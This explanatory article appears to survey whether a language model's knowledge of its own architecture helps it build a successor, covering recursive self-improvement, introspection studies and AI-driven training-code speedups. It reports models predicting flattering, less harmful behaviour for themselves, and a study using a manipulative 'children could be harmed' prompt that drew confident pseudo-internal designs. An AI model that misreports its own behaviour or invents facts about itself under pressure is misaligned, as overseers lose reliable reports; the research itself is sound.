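# Can a language model that knows its own architecture help build its successor?

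## Architecture, weights and the steps of building a successor

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these networks on very large collections of text. They then train them further to follow instructions and to act as agents, which work in steps using tools, such as running code and reading the results. Developers eventually replace each model with a successor, and language models now do part of the work of building it, mainly by writing code. Some researchers and developers have also given a model the source code, run records or weights of a model like itself. How much can such a model contribute to its successor, and how much of that contribution depends on information about its own design? "Design" covers several different things here, which a very small model is enough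 to distinguish.

### One small transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. One of the smallest complete examples is *microgpt*, a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in February 2026. The program learns from a list of names, about 32,000 according to the teaching page *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, and then makes up new ones. It splits each name into characters, of which there are 27: the letters a to z and a marker for the boundary of a name.

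The network turns each character into a list of 16 numbers and adds 16 more that stand for its position. An "attention" step then mixes in information from earlier characters, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each name. A "feed-forward" step transforms the result at each position, and a final step produces a probability for each of the 27 possible next characters. This arrangement of layers, with their sizes and connections, is the architecture. The weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and anyone who has the sizes can count them:

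| Part of the network | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Character table | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position table | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention | four grids of 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward step | 16 × 64 and 64 × 16 | 2,048 |
| Output | 16 × 27 | 432 |
| Total | | 4,192 |

The training recipe is everything else that determines how a training run turns out: the data (here the names), the objective, the optimiser and the schedule. Karpathy uses the usual objective, which is to minimise the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. The optimiser, a standard method called Adam, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. According to xskill, a site that carries the post with a summary, the loss starts at about 3.3 and falls to 2.37 after roughly a minute on a laptop. Guessing blindly among 27 characters gives a loss of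 ln 27, or about 3.3. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to a choice among about eleven equally likely characters, which is enough for plausible names.

Training code is the software that carries out the recipe on particular hardware. Karpathy's version handles one number at a time, while a company's version does the same kind of arithmetic on large blocks of numbers spread over many chips. An engineer who improves the company's version can shorten a training run without changing the trained model much.

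*microgpt* has no harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions, because it only invents names and doesn't need to act as an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around them, which the paper calls the "scaffold". A developer can change either part without changing the other.

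Karpathy's description of everything beyond his 200 lines as "just efficiency" is fair as a remark about algorithms, but it doesn't explain where a large model's abilities come from. His older program *nanoGPT* defines a GPT model in about 300 lines and the training loop in about 300 more. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about four days on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. According to Mintlify's documentation, the same program can also load the weights that OpenAI published for GPT-2, in four sizes from 124 million to 1,558 million weights. Going from the smallest to the largest means changing a few settings, chiefly the number of layers and their width, but the file of weights grows more than twelvefold, to about three gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

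A few hundred lines of code, which a person can read in an afternoon, define the architecture. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, which are numbers set during training, and today's large models have many billions of them. Someone who has only the code has a network that produces random output until someone pays to train it.

### Four levels of knowledge

A developer can disclose a model's design, to the model itself or to anyone else, in quite different degrees of detail.

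1. A general description. For *microgpt* this would be "a small transformer that learns from names and predicts one character at a time". It lets the reader bring in whatever the published literature has to offer on transformers, and little more.
2. A specification, exact enough to compute size, memory use and cost. A layer of width *d* in the GPT-2 family has about 12*d*² weights in its attention and feed-forward steps. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers of width 1,600, so the rule gives 1.47 billion, and the tables for words and positions account for nearly all the rest. A specification also answers "what if" questions about size: doubling *microgpt*'s width to 32 would raise its count from 4,192 to 14,528. Whether the wider network would invent better names is another matter, and no formula in the specification settles it.
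3. The source code with records of past runs. The code shows details that a specification leaves out, and the records show what the developers tried, what each attempt cost and how far the loss fell. Failed attempts are probably the most valuable part, since outsiders rarely see them.
4. The weights, with the means to run them. Whoever has these can test the model on any input, measure what happens inside it, train it further or change the numbers directly.

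A higher level does not always include the ones below it. For example, a person who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) usually gets the specification too, but often not the training code or the records.

If a company builds a successor from model A's code, whoever does the work has to understand that code, whether that is a human engineer, model A or some other model B. Reading it helps model A for the same reason it helps the engineer. The fact that the code describes model A matters only if model A can do more with it than an equally able model B could, perhaps because model A predicts its own behaviour better. To isolate this effect, an experiment would give one group of runs the model's own design and another group an equally detailed design of a different model, with the same task for both. Comparing runs with and without documentation would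 show only that documentation helps.

### The steps of the work, and what counts as help

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, offer a fairly full list of what AI developers do. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, start with finding a problem worth solving and go on through benchmarks, new methods, experiment design, execution and error analysis to infrastructure, safety work and deployment. For a successor model the work comes down to six steps, which developers run through many times and rarely in strict order:

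- Data: gathering text, filtering it, and generating more of it, often with an existing model.
- Architecture and recipe: choosing the layers and their sizes, the objective, the optimiser and the schedule. Developers usually try ideas on small models first, because a full run is too expensive to repeat.
- Training code: making the run fast and stable on the hardware at hand.
- Later training: turning a network that continues text into an assistant or agent, through example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that pass some test.
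- Evaluation: finding out what the trained model can do, where it fails and whether it is safe to release.
- Choice of what to try: deciding which of many possible experiments deserves the chips and the weeks.

Knowing the architecture should matter more for some steps of building a successor than for others. Memory use and speed depend directly on layer sizes, so someone writing training code can hardly work without a specification, while someone filtering web pages can mostly ignore it.

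Weston and Foerster also sort the meanings of "self-improvement" by what the system can change: its parameters (the weights), its training data, its objective, its architecture or its overall code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that learns from its own outputs also affects its training data, and one that grades those outputs also affects its objective. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build better AI systems that are themselves better at building the next ones, and all five could change. In 2025 they classed this as a theoretical vision and described the quest for AI that rewrites its own architecture and code as "still in its infancy".

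A model's help is meaningful here if it leads to a result that the developers would otherwise have reached later, at greater cost or not at all. If a model proposes a learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) that a routine search would have found overnight, it has saved one night. Counting the lines of code a model wrote is not enough to show that its help was meaningful, because the count doesn't show how long people would have needed to write those lines or whether the lines mattered.

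A model's general skill at AI research is easy to confuse with the benefit of showing it its own design. Let *C*₀ be the resources needed to reach some result without a model, *C*₁ the resources needed with a model that has only public knowledge, and *C*₂ the resources needed with the same model once it can see its own design. Then *C*₀ − *C*₁ measures general skill at AI research, and *C*₁ − *C*₂ measures the value of disclosing the design. A developer who has a model work inside the company's codebase gets both benefits at once and observes only their sum, *C*₀ − *C*₂, which may be large even if the disclosure contributed almost nothing.

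### Where the idea came from

The oldest well-known version of the argument depends entirely on general skill. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument requires the machine to be good at designing machines but not to inspect itself, though its own plans are one more thing it could study.

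Good gave no detailed design, but his guess about the hardware seems reasonable today. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, so teaching it would resemble teaching a child. The designers would find the right parameters by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment.

Self-knowledge became central only later. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defended his claim to have coined the term "seed AI", which he explained as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) developed the idea by distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a fixed improver acts on a growing stock of material, as when human culture grew while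 brains stayed roughly the same. In strong self-improvement, each gain also improves the improver. Whether strong self-improvement speeds up over time is a separate question, and Yudkowsky warned against assuming that it follows an exponential curve.

Two of his points bear directly on language models. He expected an early seed AI to work only on small parts of itself, with clear measures of success supplied by the programmers, because any complex system is hard to understand, even when that system is the AI itself. He also described a stage at which the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work, but overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.

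Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, gave the idea its strictest form. The program that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes starts with two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a searcher for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards of actions, what its makers know of the environment, and its own initial code. The goal is a utility, typically the expected sum of future rewards:

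$$U_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \;\middle|\; m, e \,\right]$$

Here *U* is the utility at time step *t*, *r* is the reward at each step from then on, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and *m* and *e* are the current states of the machine and its environment. The expectation is taken over what the environment might do.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When a proof succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone would also mean continuing the search, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. This is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

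A Gödel machine must skip every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, which is a severe limitation. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. With limited time and memory, the machine must also skip improvements whose proofs would take too long to find. In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical implementations did not yet exist, and Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, still treat the machine as a theoretical upper limit.

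Programs that edited parts of themselves existed by then. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its rules of thumb as code that it could modify and test. Ren and colleagues, following Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism, note that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and threw out the unproductive rules.

### Why a trained network fits the picture only in part

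EURISKO's rules were code, so people could find out what the program could do by reading them. This works much less well with *microgpt*, because its 200 lines are the same before training, when the loss is 3.3, and after it, when the loss is 2.37. A reader can see from them how the network learns, but not which names it has become more likely to generate. Likewise, a much larger language model that reads its own source code learns how its developers produced it, but very little about what it can do.

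The model could load its weights and read the numbers instead, but they come without comments or named parts. The Gödel machine's definition covers weights, since its proofs may refer to any part of the machine's memory. But no one has a set of axioms from which to prove that changing a given weight makes a language model more capable. Researchers can calculate changes to weights for particular purposes, but their methods rely on measurement and approximation.

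Rewriting the source code is also slower than the older accounts suggest. When the Gödel machine changes its code, the new program runs at once. When someone doubles the width of *microgpt*, the new network has 14,528 weights, which the old 4,192 numbers can't fill, so they have to train it again or find a way to carry the old numbers over. Retraining *microgpt* takes a few minutes. Retraining a leading company's model takes data, many chips and a long time, and the developers learn whether the change was worth it only from the experiment.

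The old picture fits the harness best. Prompts, tools and control logic are text and code that a model can read, rewrite and use on its next attempt without any training. Ren and colleagues describe two routes to self-improvement. An agent can edit its harness directly, which is usually quick and easy to undo. Or it can produce experience, examples and judgements from which a separate training procedure computes new weights, which is slower and more expensive but changes the model itself. On the second route the model supplies training material and perhaps code, and the optimiser sets the weights, much as Good expected of a machine that learns like a child.

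## What a model knows of its own architecture and what a specification adds

An agent can read its harness by opening the files, but it can't learn its architecture through ordinary work, because predicting text doesn't reveal how many layers the model has. If a model states its layer count, the number comes from its training text, later training, its prompt, a document it looked up, or a guess.

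Training text is a poor source of information about a model's own architecture. Developers collect the text before the main training run, and they usually publish a description of the finished model after the run, if they publish one at all. The text covers earlier models at length and includes thousands of papers on designs that few developers ever adopted. A model trained on it can explain transformers well, but it has to base its account of itself on published work about other models.

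Developers can add facts about the model in later training or in the prompt, and they do this for simple facts. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) doubt that a model is introspecting when it correctly calls itself GPT-4o, since the fact probably came from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or from the prompt. If a model gave its correct layer count, someone had most likely disclosed that to it too.

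A later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reports an early test in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of two-choice questions about its own technical nature, where guessing would give 50%. The questions included whether human feedback can change its weights, and whether Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, or Frank Sinatra mattered more to its development. Anyone who knows what a language model is could answer most of these, so the score is little evidence of knowledge about GPT-4 in particular. The paper also describes a 2022 case in which a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address, and the model made up code that called a large language model much like itself.

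### Sixty requests for a design

Current models produce far more elaborate answers. In *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, Khadangi (2026) gave six of them the same three prompts, running ten separate sessions with each model. The models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, Grok 4.6 from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google.

The first prompt places the model in a performance review, before an audience that ranges from children to machine-learning experts. A child asks what architecture the model would prefer to have. The prompt tells the model to speak freely about the constraints of its current backbone (the main stack of layers) and to sketch a better one. It also says that the model must be transparent because children are present, and that avoiding the question could harm them. In the second prompt, the child turns out to be a mathematics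 olympiad champion who wants details. The third asks for a diagram of the full backbone in text characters. The requests become more technical, but the models receive no evidence about their real internals at any stage.

Most of the answers described much the same design, with a working state that persists while the network refines it, a variable amount of computation per problem, a separate memory, specialist modules, a checking step and a rule for when to stop. In one or two of each model's ten sessions, the answer was much more detailed and looked like an internal engineering document. Astra wrote that it could not inspect its complete implementation, then specified a width of 1,024, 128 working slots and up to 32 rounds of repeated computation. Grok distinguished what xAI had published about Grok 1 from the unpublished details of later models, then gave a design with 48 layers and 64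 specialist modules, four of them active at a time. Gemini introduced its design as a preferred future one, but some of its later wording could be read as a description of the present model.

These numbers are not evidence of how the companies build their models. Khadangi points out that nearly every component has a published precedent. For example, all twenty Claude sessions proposed a network that reads raw bytes instead of ready-made pieces of words, and the *Byte Latent Transformer* paper had already described such a network. Training on the same papers also explains the resemblance between proposals from different companies' models at least as well as inside knowledge does, since there is no particular reason to expect four companies to have built the same thing.

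Khadangi ran control sessions that kept the architectural request but left out the audience of children, and the designs became much more varied. The framing therefore affected the answers, though the comparison can't show whether the children, the demand for transparency or the threat of harm was responsible. A report of a fixed fact shouldn't change with the framing, but the prompt was mainly a request for a preferred design, and preferences can reasonably vary.

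The study has other weaknesses. Its single author judged how similar the answers were by reading them and noting which features appeared. The six products also run under different hidden instructions, and the most detailed examples come from the unusual sessions, as the paper makes clear. A more informative study would ask open-weight models about their current architecture, without tools or documents, and check each answer against the published specification.

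The proposals may still be useful to someone building a successor, since a model that knows the literature well can suggest sensible combinations of published ideas. But this is general skill at AI research, and an equally well-read model from another company could do the same.

### Do models know their own behaviour any better?

It might seem easier for a model to know its behaviour than its layer count, since the same weights produce both the behaviour and the report. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour, using nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries from six companies. Three models were entered twice, with and without a reasoning step. In one evaluation, a model answers exam questions and then the user pushes back. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each school subject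 and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means that predictions and measurements rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no relation.

| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| Its measured behaviour in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28, a different model given the same record |
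| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

Giving models more information improved their predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. When each model saw the exact questions, its answers fitted its own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. The simple average of other models' behaviour predicted a model's behaviour at +0.53, even though it used none of that model's answers. Some evaluations did have model-specific behaviour to predict, and on certain tests of agents the researchers estimated that it made up as much as 97% of the reliably measured variation. Naming the model as the subject mainly made the answers more flattering, since models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

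Larger models were not detectably better at this, although the confidence interval was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of rate they had trained on, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other kinds. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions could partly describe how they behaved before it.

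Fine-tuning can leave a model able to make some true statements about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code they write is insecure, though no example had said so. Both this and the results of Blandfort and Pawar concern tendencies in behaviour, which may change when a model is trained to describe them. For example, training a model to state how often it gives in to pressure may change how often it does so. Training a model to state that it has 64 layers doesn't change its architecture, so a developer could install a specification by fine-tuning without making it false. The specification would be a stored fact like any other, though, and pasting it into the prompt takes less work and makes it easier to correct.

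### What a specification makes possible

Anyone with a transformer's specification can compute how much memory it needs to store information about a long text. In the attention step, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). It uses the first, the key, to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the second, the value, to pass information to them. The software stores both because recomputing them for every new token would be slow.

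A layer usually runs several attention steps side by side, which engineers call heads, and groups of heads often share their keys and values to save memory. The storage needed is:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each list.

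Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights. Its model card, *Qwen3.8 27B*, lists 64 layers in 16 groups of four. Three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet, a substitute for attention that needs less computation, and the fourth uses full attention with 4 key-value heads of dimension 256. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) also lists 64 layers for this model and gives its weights in a two-byte format, which is also common for stored keys and values.

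The Gated DeltaNet layers keep a state of fixed size, as the page for 88plug's *Qwen3.6 27B W4A16*, a user's compressed version of an earlier model in the series, explains. Only the 16 full-attention layers add to the total as the text grows, so each token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, takes 8 GiB.

The same formula gives the cost of designs that Alibaba did not choose:

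| Design | Per token | 131,072 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 64 KiB | 8 GiB | 16 GiB |
| Full attention in all 64 layers | 256 KiB | 32 GiB | 64 GiB |
| As published, but 24 key-value heads | 384 KiB | 48 GiB | 96 GiB |
| As published, stored at one byte per number | 32 KiB | 4 GiB | 8 GiB |

These differences determine whether a long text fits in memory. At two bytes each, the 27 billion weights occupy 54 GB, which leaves 26 GB free on an 80 GB graphics processor. The published design needs about 17 GB to handle one text of 262,144 tokens, the longest it supports without extension. With full attention in every layer, the same text would need about 69 GB and would not fit.

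A specification also lets us check the parts that the formula leaves out. The card gives 48 value heads of dimension 128 for each Gated DeltaNet layer. If each head keeps a grid of 128 × 128 numbers, as is usual for this method, the state takes 1.5 MiB per layer at two bytes per number, or 72 MiB for all 48 such layers. The full-attention layers use as much memory after 1,152 tokens, so this fixed-size state adds little to the total on a long text.

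Someone who knew only that Qwen3.8-27B is a transformer with 64 layers would probably assume that all of them use attention, as in *microgpt* and GPT-2, and would overestimate the growing part of the memory fourfold. A model that relies on older descriptions of other models is likely to make the same mistake about itself. Alibaba had used the same layout as Qwen3.8-27B in earlier releases, and Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5 Medium Models*, links their low memory use to Gated DeltaNet in 75% of the layers. But a model whose training text stops before those releases cannot have learned from it that its own layers follow this pattern.

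By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. A network with 27 billion weights would therefore need about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for a trillion tokens. A specification of the architecture gives the number of weights but not the number of training tokens, which is part of the training recipe, so it isn't enough to calculate the total.

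### What the specification leaves out

The card's list of sizes doesn't explain why Alibaba uses full attention in one layer of four. The company may have tried one in two and one in eight and found both worse, or it may have kept the ratio from the earlier Qwen3-Next because it had worked there. The specification would be the same in either case, but the two histories would suggest quite different next experiments.

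*Qwen3.5*, a survey of recent designs on the Hugging Face site, notes that major Chinese developers handle attention in different ways. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 use multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form, and GLM-5 adds a method from DeepSeek in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. A reader with all the specifications could calculate the memory each design needs, but would need experiments to find out which one loses the least accuracy for the memory it saves. The companies that ran those experiments may not have published the failures.

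A capable model can partly make up for this with judgement. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tested how well models predict the results of real training runs, and frontier models did far better than chance. But they were less reliable about architectures than about optimisers, and they often kept the same preference when a change of dataset should have reversed it. Worked examples and extra computation at answer time helped little. Some systems supply past results along with the specification, as the predictor in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does when such results exist.

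The value of a specification also depends on what else the model can do. An agent that can run the network can measure its memory use directly and doesn't need the formula, although the formula is quicker for comparing hundreds of candidate designs. Any competent reader can do this arithmetic, and it is no easier when the 64 layers are the reader's own.

### Whether it matters that the design is the model's own

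Researchers call the possible exception *privileged access*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, states the hypothesis roughly as follows: with suitable prompting or training, a model can access facts about its own internal computation that an observer could not reliably infer from its behaviour.

The usual test for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward*. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character of a reply. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts itself better, it may be using information the second lacks. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama 70B, even though GPT-4o was generally stronger. The method did not work on more complex tasks, such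 as predicting properties of a story the model would write.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeats a caution from Binder and colleagues that a model could predict the second character of its answer by self-simulation, computing the answer it would give and then reading off the character. If so, the result has little bearing on architecture, because a model that simulates its answer learns only what it would have said, and it can't find out from that how many layers it has.

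Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next token, is a closer parallel to architecture because, like the layer count, it is a technical fact about the system rather than an opinion or a habit. Song and colleagues asked models to write a sentence and then estimate their own temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting was, and a different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well. One experiment on one setting isn't decisive, but it counts against the idea that models can sense how their developers have configured them.

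The best evidence for privileged access comes from asking models more direct questions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used standard research methods to find out what happens inside a model, then fine-tuned several models to predict the findings on three tasks.

In the first task, the researchers took a pattern of internal activity from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and fed it as if it were a word to the explaining model, which had to describe what kind of text produces that pattern. In the second, they replaced part of the internal activity during one sentence ("Paris is the capital of") with activity from another ("Rome is the capital of"), and the explaining model had to predict how the output would change. In the third, it had to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change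 the answer.

The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the model to explain in the second and third tasks. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of the replaced activity exactly in 64.0% of cases, against 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was larger for the hints, at 83.4% against 58.1%. Without the training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% and 8.9% on the two tasks, so whatever access it had to its own workings was of little use until researchers trained it to answer such questions.

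The first task shows where the advantage probably comes from. The scores below are for describing patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B:

| Explaining model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version with further training | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an untrained converter | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a trained converter | 74.1 |

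The two close relatives did as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, partly because its activation vectors have a different length and the researchers had to add a converter. Training the converter beforehand to match the two models' activations more closely recovered most of the loss. Li and colleagues conclude that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one explains the other. On harder material, such as complete snapshots of a model's activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1, which fits this conclusion.

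The word "privileged" is slightly misleading because a close relative also succeeds, so the benefit seems to come from resemblance more than from identity. The benefit also requires access to internal activity or training on many examples of the model's behaviour, which is much more than a written specification. Self-explanation saved data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on the first task, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own. A developer studying a model's internals might therefore sensibly begin with a fine-tuned copy of that model. The copy may also help to explain a successor that continues from the same weights, but there is less reason to expect this if the developer trains the successor from scratch.

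Other results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with those from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped an outside predictor more in every family tested, including Gemma 3, which writes no reasoning trace that could have given it an advantage.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how a change in the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on claims about itself and about the other, and each judged claims about the other as well as the other did itself. Li and colleagues used nearly the same two models, so the kind of question probably explains the difference. Multiple-choice questions with hints may be easier for a model to simulate than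 ordinary conversations.

In another negative result, models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no more closely than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage there too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, which seems right. All of it concerns behaviour and internal activity, and none of it tests whether a model uses its own specification better than another model's.

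*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested whether a network can use knowledge of its own structure to change itself, using small networks rather than language models. The system disabled or replaced parts of a network, recorded the results, and learned to predict the effects of changes it had not yet tried. Choosing changes by these predictions worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a simpler policy that used the recorded results directly. The records were useful, but an outside program could have used them too.

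### An experiment that would separate the effects

A direct test would independently vary whether the task concerns the model's own design or another model's and whether the model receives the specification.

| | Without the specification | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Task on its own design | *a* | *b* |
| Task on another model's design | *c* | *d* |

Each letter stands for an average result, for example the share of proposed changes that lower validation loss at equal training cost in a small version of the design. The difference *b* − *a* measures how much disclosure helps a model to improve its own design. The difference *d* − *c* measures how much the same kind of document helps with someone else's. What the model gains from the design being its own is

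$$D = (b - a) - (d - c)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the specification raises the share of successful proposals from 30% to 60% on the model's own design and from 30% to 58% on the other design. About 28 of the 30 points gained on its own design would then come from having documentation, and only 2 from the design being its own. Someone who compared only *a* with *b* would credit all 30 points to self-knowledge.

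The experiment needs two models of similar ability with different architectures, and each should work on both designs. Otherwise a difference between the rows might only mean that one design is easier to improve. Open-weight models suit this best because outsiders can verify their specifications. The researchers would first have to check that neither model learned the published details in training, since a model that did can't serve in the "without" column.

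It is hard to withhold the specification from an agent that edits training code, because the agent can read the architecture in the code. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) ran into this problem when it withheld the records of earlier trials from its agents, which still had to read the current code to edit it. The task would be cleaner if the agent only proposed changes in words and a separate program or engineer carried them out.

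The label on the document could also cause error. Blandfort and Pawar found that naming a model as the subject of a question shifts its answers, so the words "this is your architecture" might change the proposals without adding any information. Researchers could test this by presenting each specification with a true label, a false label and no label. If a false label helps as much as a true one, the effect comes from the wording.

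A small effect would also take many runs to detect. If about half of all proposals succeed and each of the four cells has *n* independent runs, the standard error of *D* (the typical size of its random error) is about 1/√*n*. With 100 runs per cell, that is 10 percentage points, far too large to detect a true difference of 2 points. Even for a difference of 10 points to be two standard errors from zero, each cell needs about 400 runs, or 1,600 in all, and each run may include training a small network.

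No one appears to have published this experiment for architecture. The nearest result is from *Strangers to Themselves*, where Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of measured behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. The result could differ for a specification, since it describes fixed facts and the task would be design instead of prediction.

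## Speeding up the code that trains a model

Training code depends heavily on the specification. Improvements to the code are unusually easy to measure, because a better version does the same training in less time, so a developer can let an agent make hundreds of attempts without a person judging each one.

### How an agent makes a program faster

The agent starts with training code that works but is slower than it could be, then repeats these steps:

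1. It finds a slow part. A profiler, a tool that records how long each operation takes, might show that one training step takes 100 milliseconds: 40 for attention, 30 for the feed-forward steps, 10 for the optimiser and 20 in which the chips wait for data.
2. It rewrites that part. For example, the program could fetch the next batch of text while the chips are still working on the current one, so that they no longer wait.
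3. It checks that the output is still correct. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, so the check has to allow small differences.
4. It times the new version, preferably more than once because run times vary. In this example a step now takes 80 milliseconds, which makes the program 1.25 times as fast.
5. It keeps the change if the output is correct and the time is shorter, and goes back to the profiler.

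An agent can remove the wait for data while knowing almost nothing about the architecture, but reducing the 40 milliseconds spent on attention is harder without knowing the layer sizes.

Much of the success comes from repeated attempts with feedback. KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025, contains 250 tasks in which a model tries to write code that runs faster than PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. *AutoSci* (2026) summarises early results in which the model DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on tasks of medium difficulty 36% of the time at the first attempt and 72% after ten rounds of feedback.

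### Anthropic's repeated test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

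Anthropic warns that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Making a program 52 times as fast removes 98% of its running time, and a leading company's training code is very unlikely to contain that much waste. Large, well-tuned training runs commonly reach roughly 30 to 50% of their chips' theoretical maximum speed. At 40%, even perfect code would be only 2.5 times as fast, unless it also changed the arithmetic, for instance by using less precise numbers.

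The comparison between models is more informative than the one with the human researcher, because each model had the same task. The rise from 3 to 52 in under a year is large. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude worked, or how far the researcher would get in two weeks, so 52 against 4 doesn't mean Claude is thirteen times as good as the researcher.

The test also measures only general skill, because Claude works on the code of a small model supplied for the purpose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety and capability report released with the model) lists an "LLM training" task in the same internal suite as a task on kernels, the small programs that do most of a model's arithmetic. A later model, Mythos Preview, achieved a 399-fold speed-up on kernels, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of its system card. Such a large speed-up probably reflects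 a slow starting point as well as a capable model.

### Why a kernel depends on shapes and hardware

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), on a graphics processor or similar chip. A tensor is like a matrix but can have any number of dimensions, and its shape is the size of each dimension. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic in a transformer. *OpEvo* (2020) explains that chips have a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and that the matrices are usually too large for the fast one. The kernel therefore divides the work into tiles, which are blocks small enough to fit.

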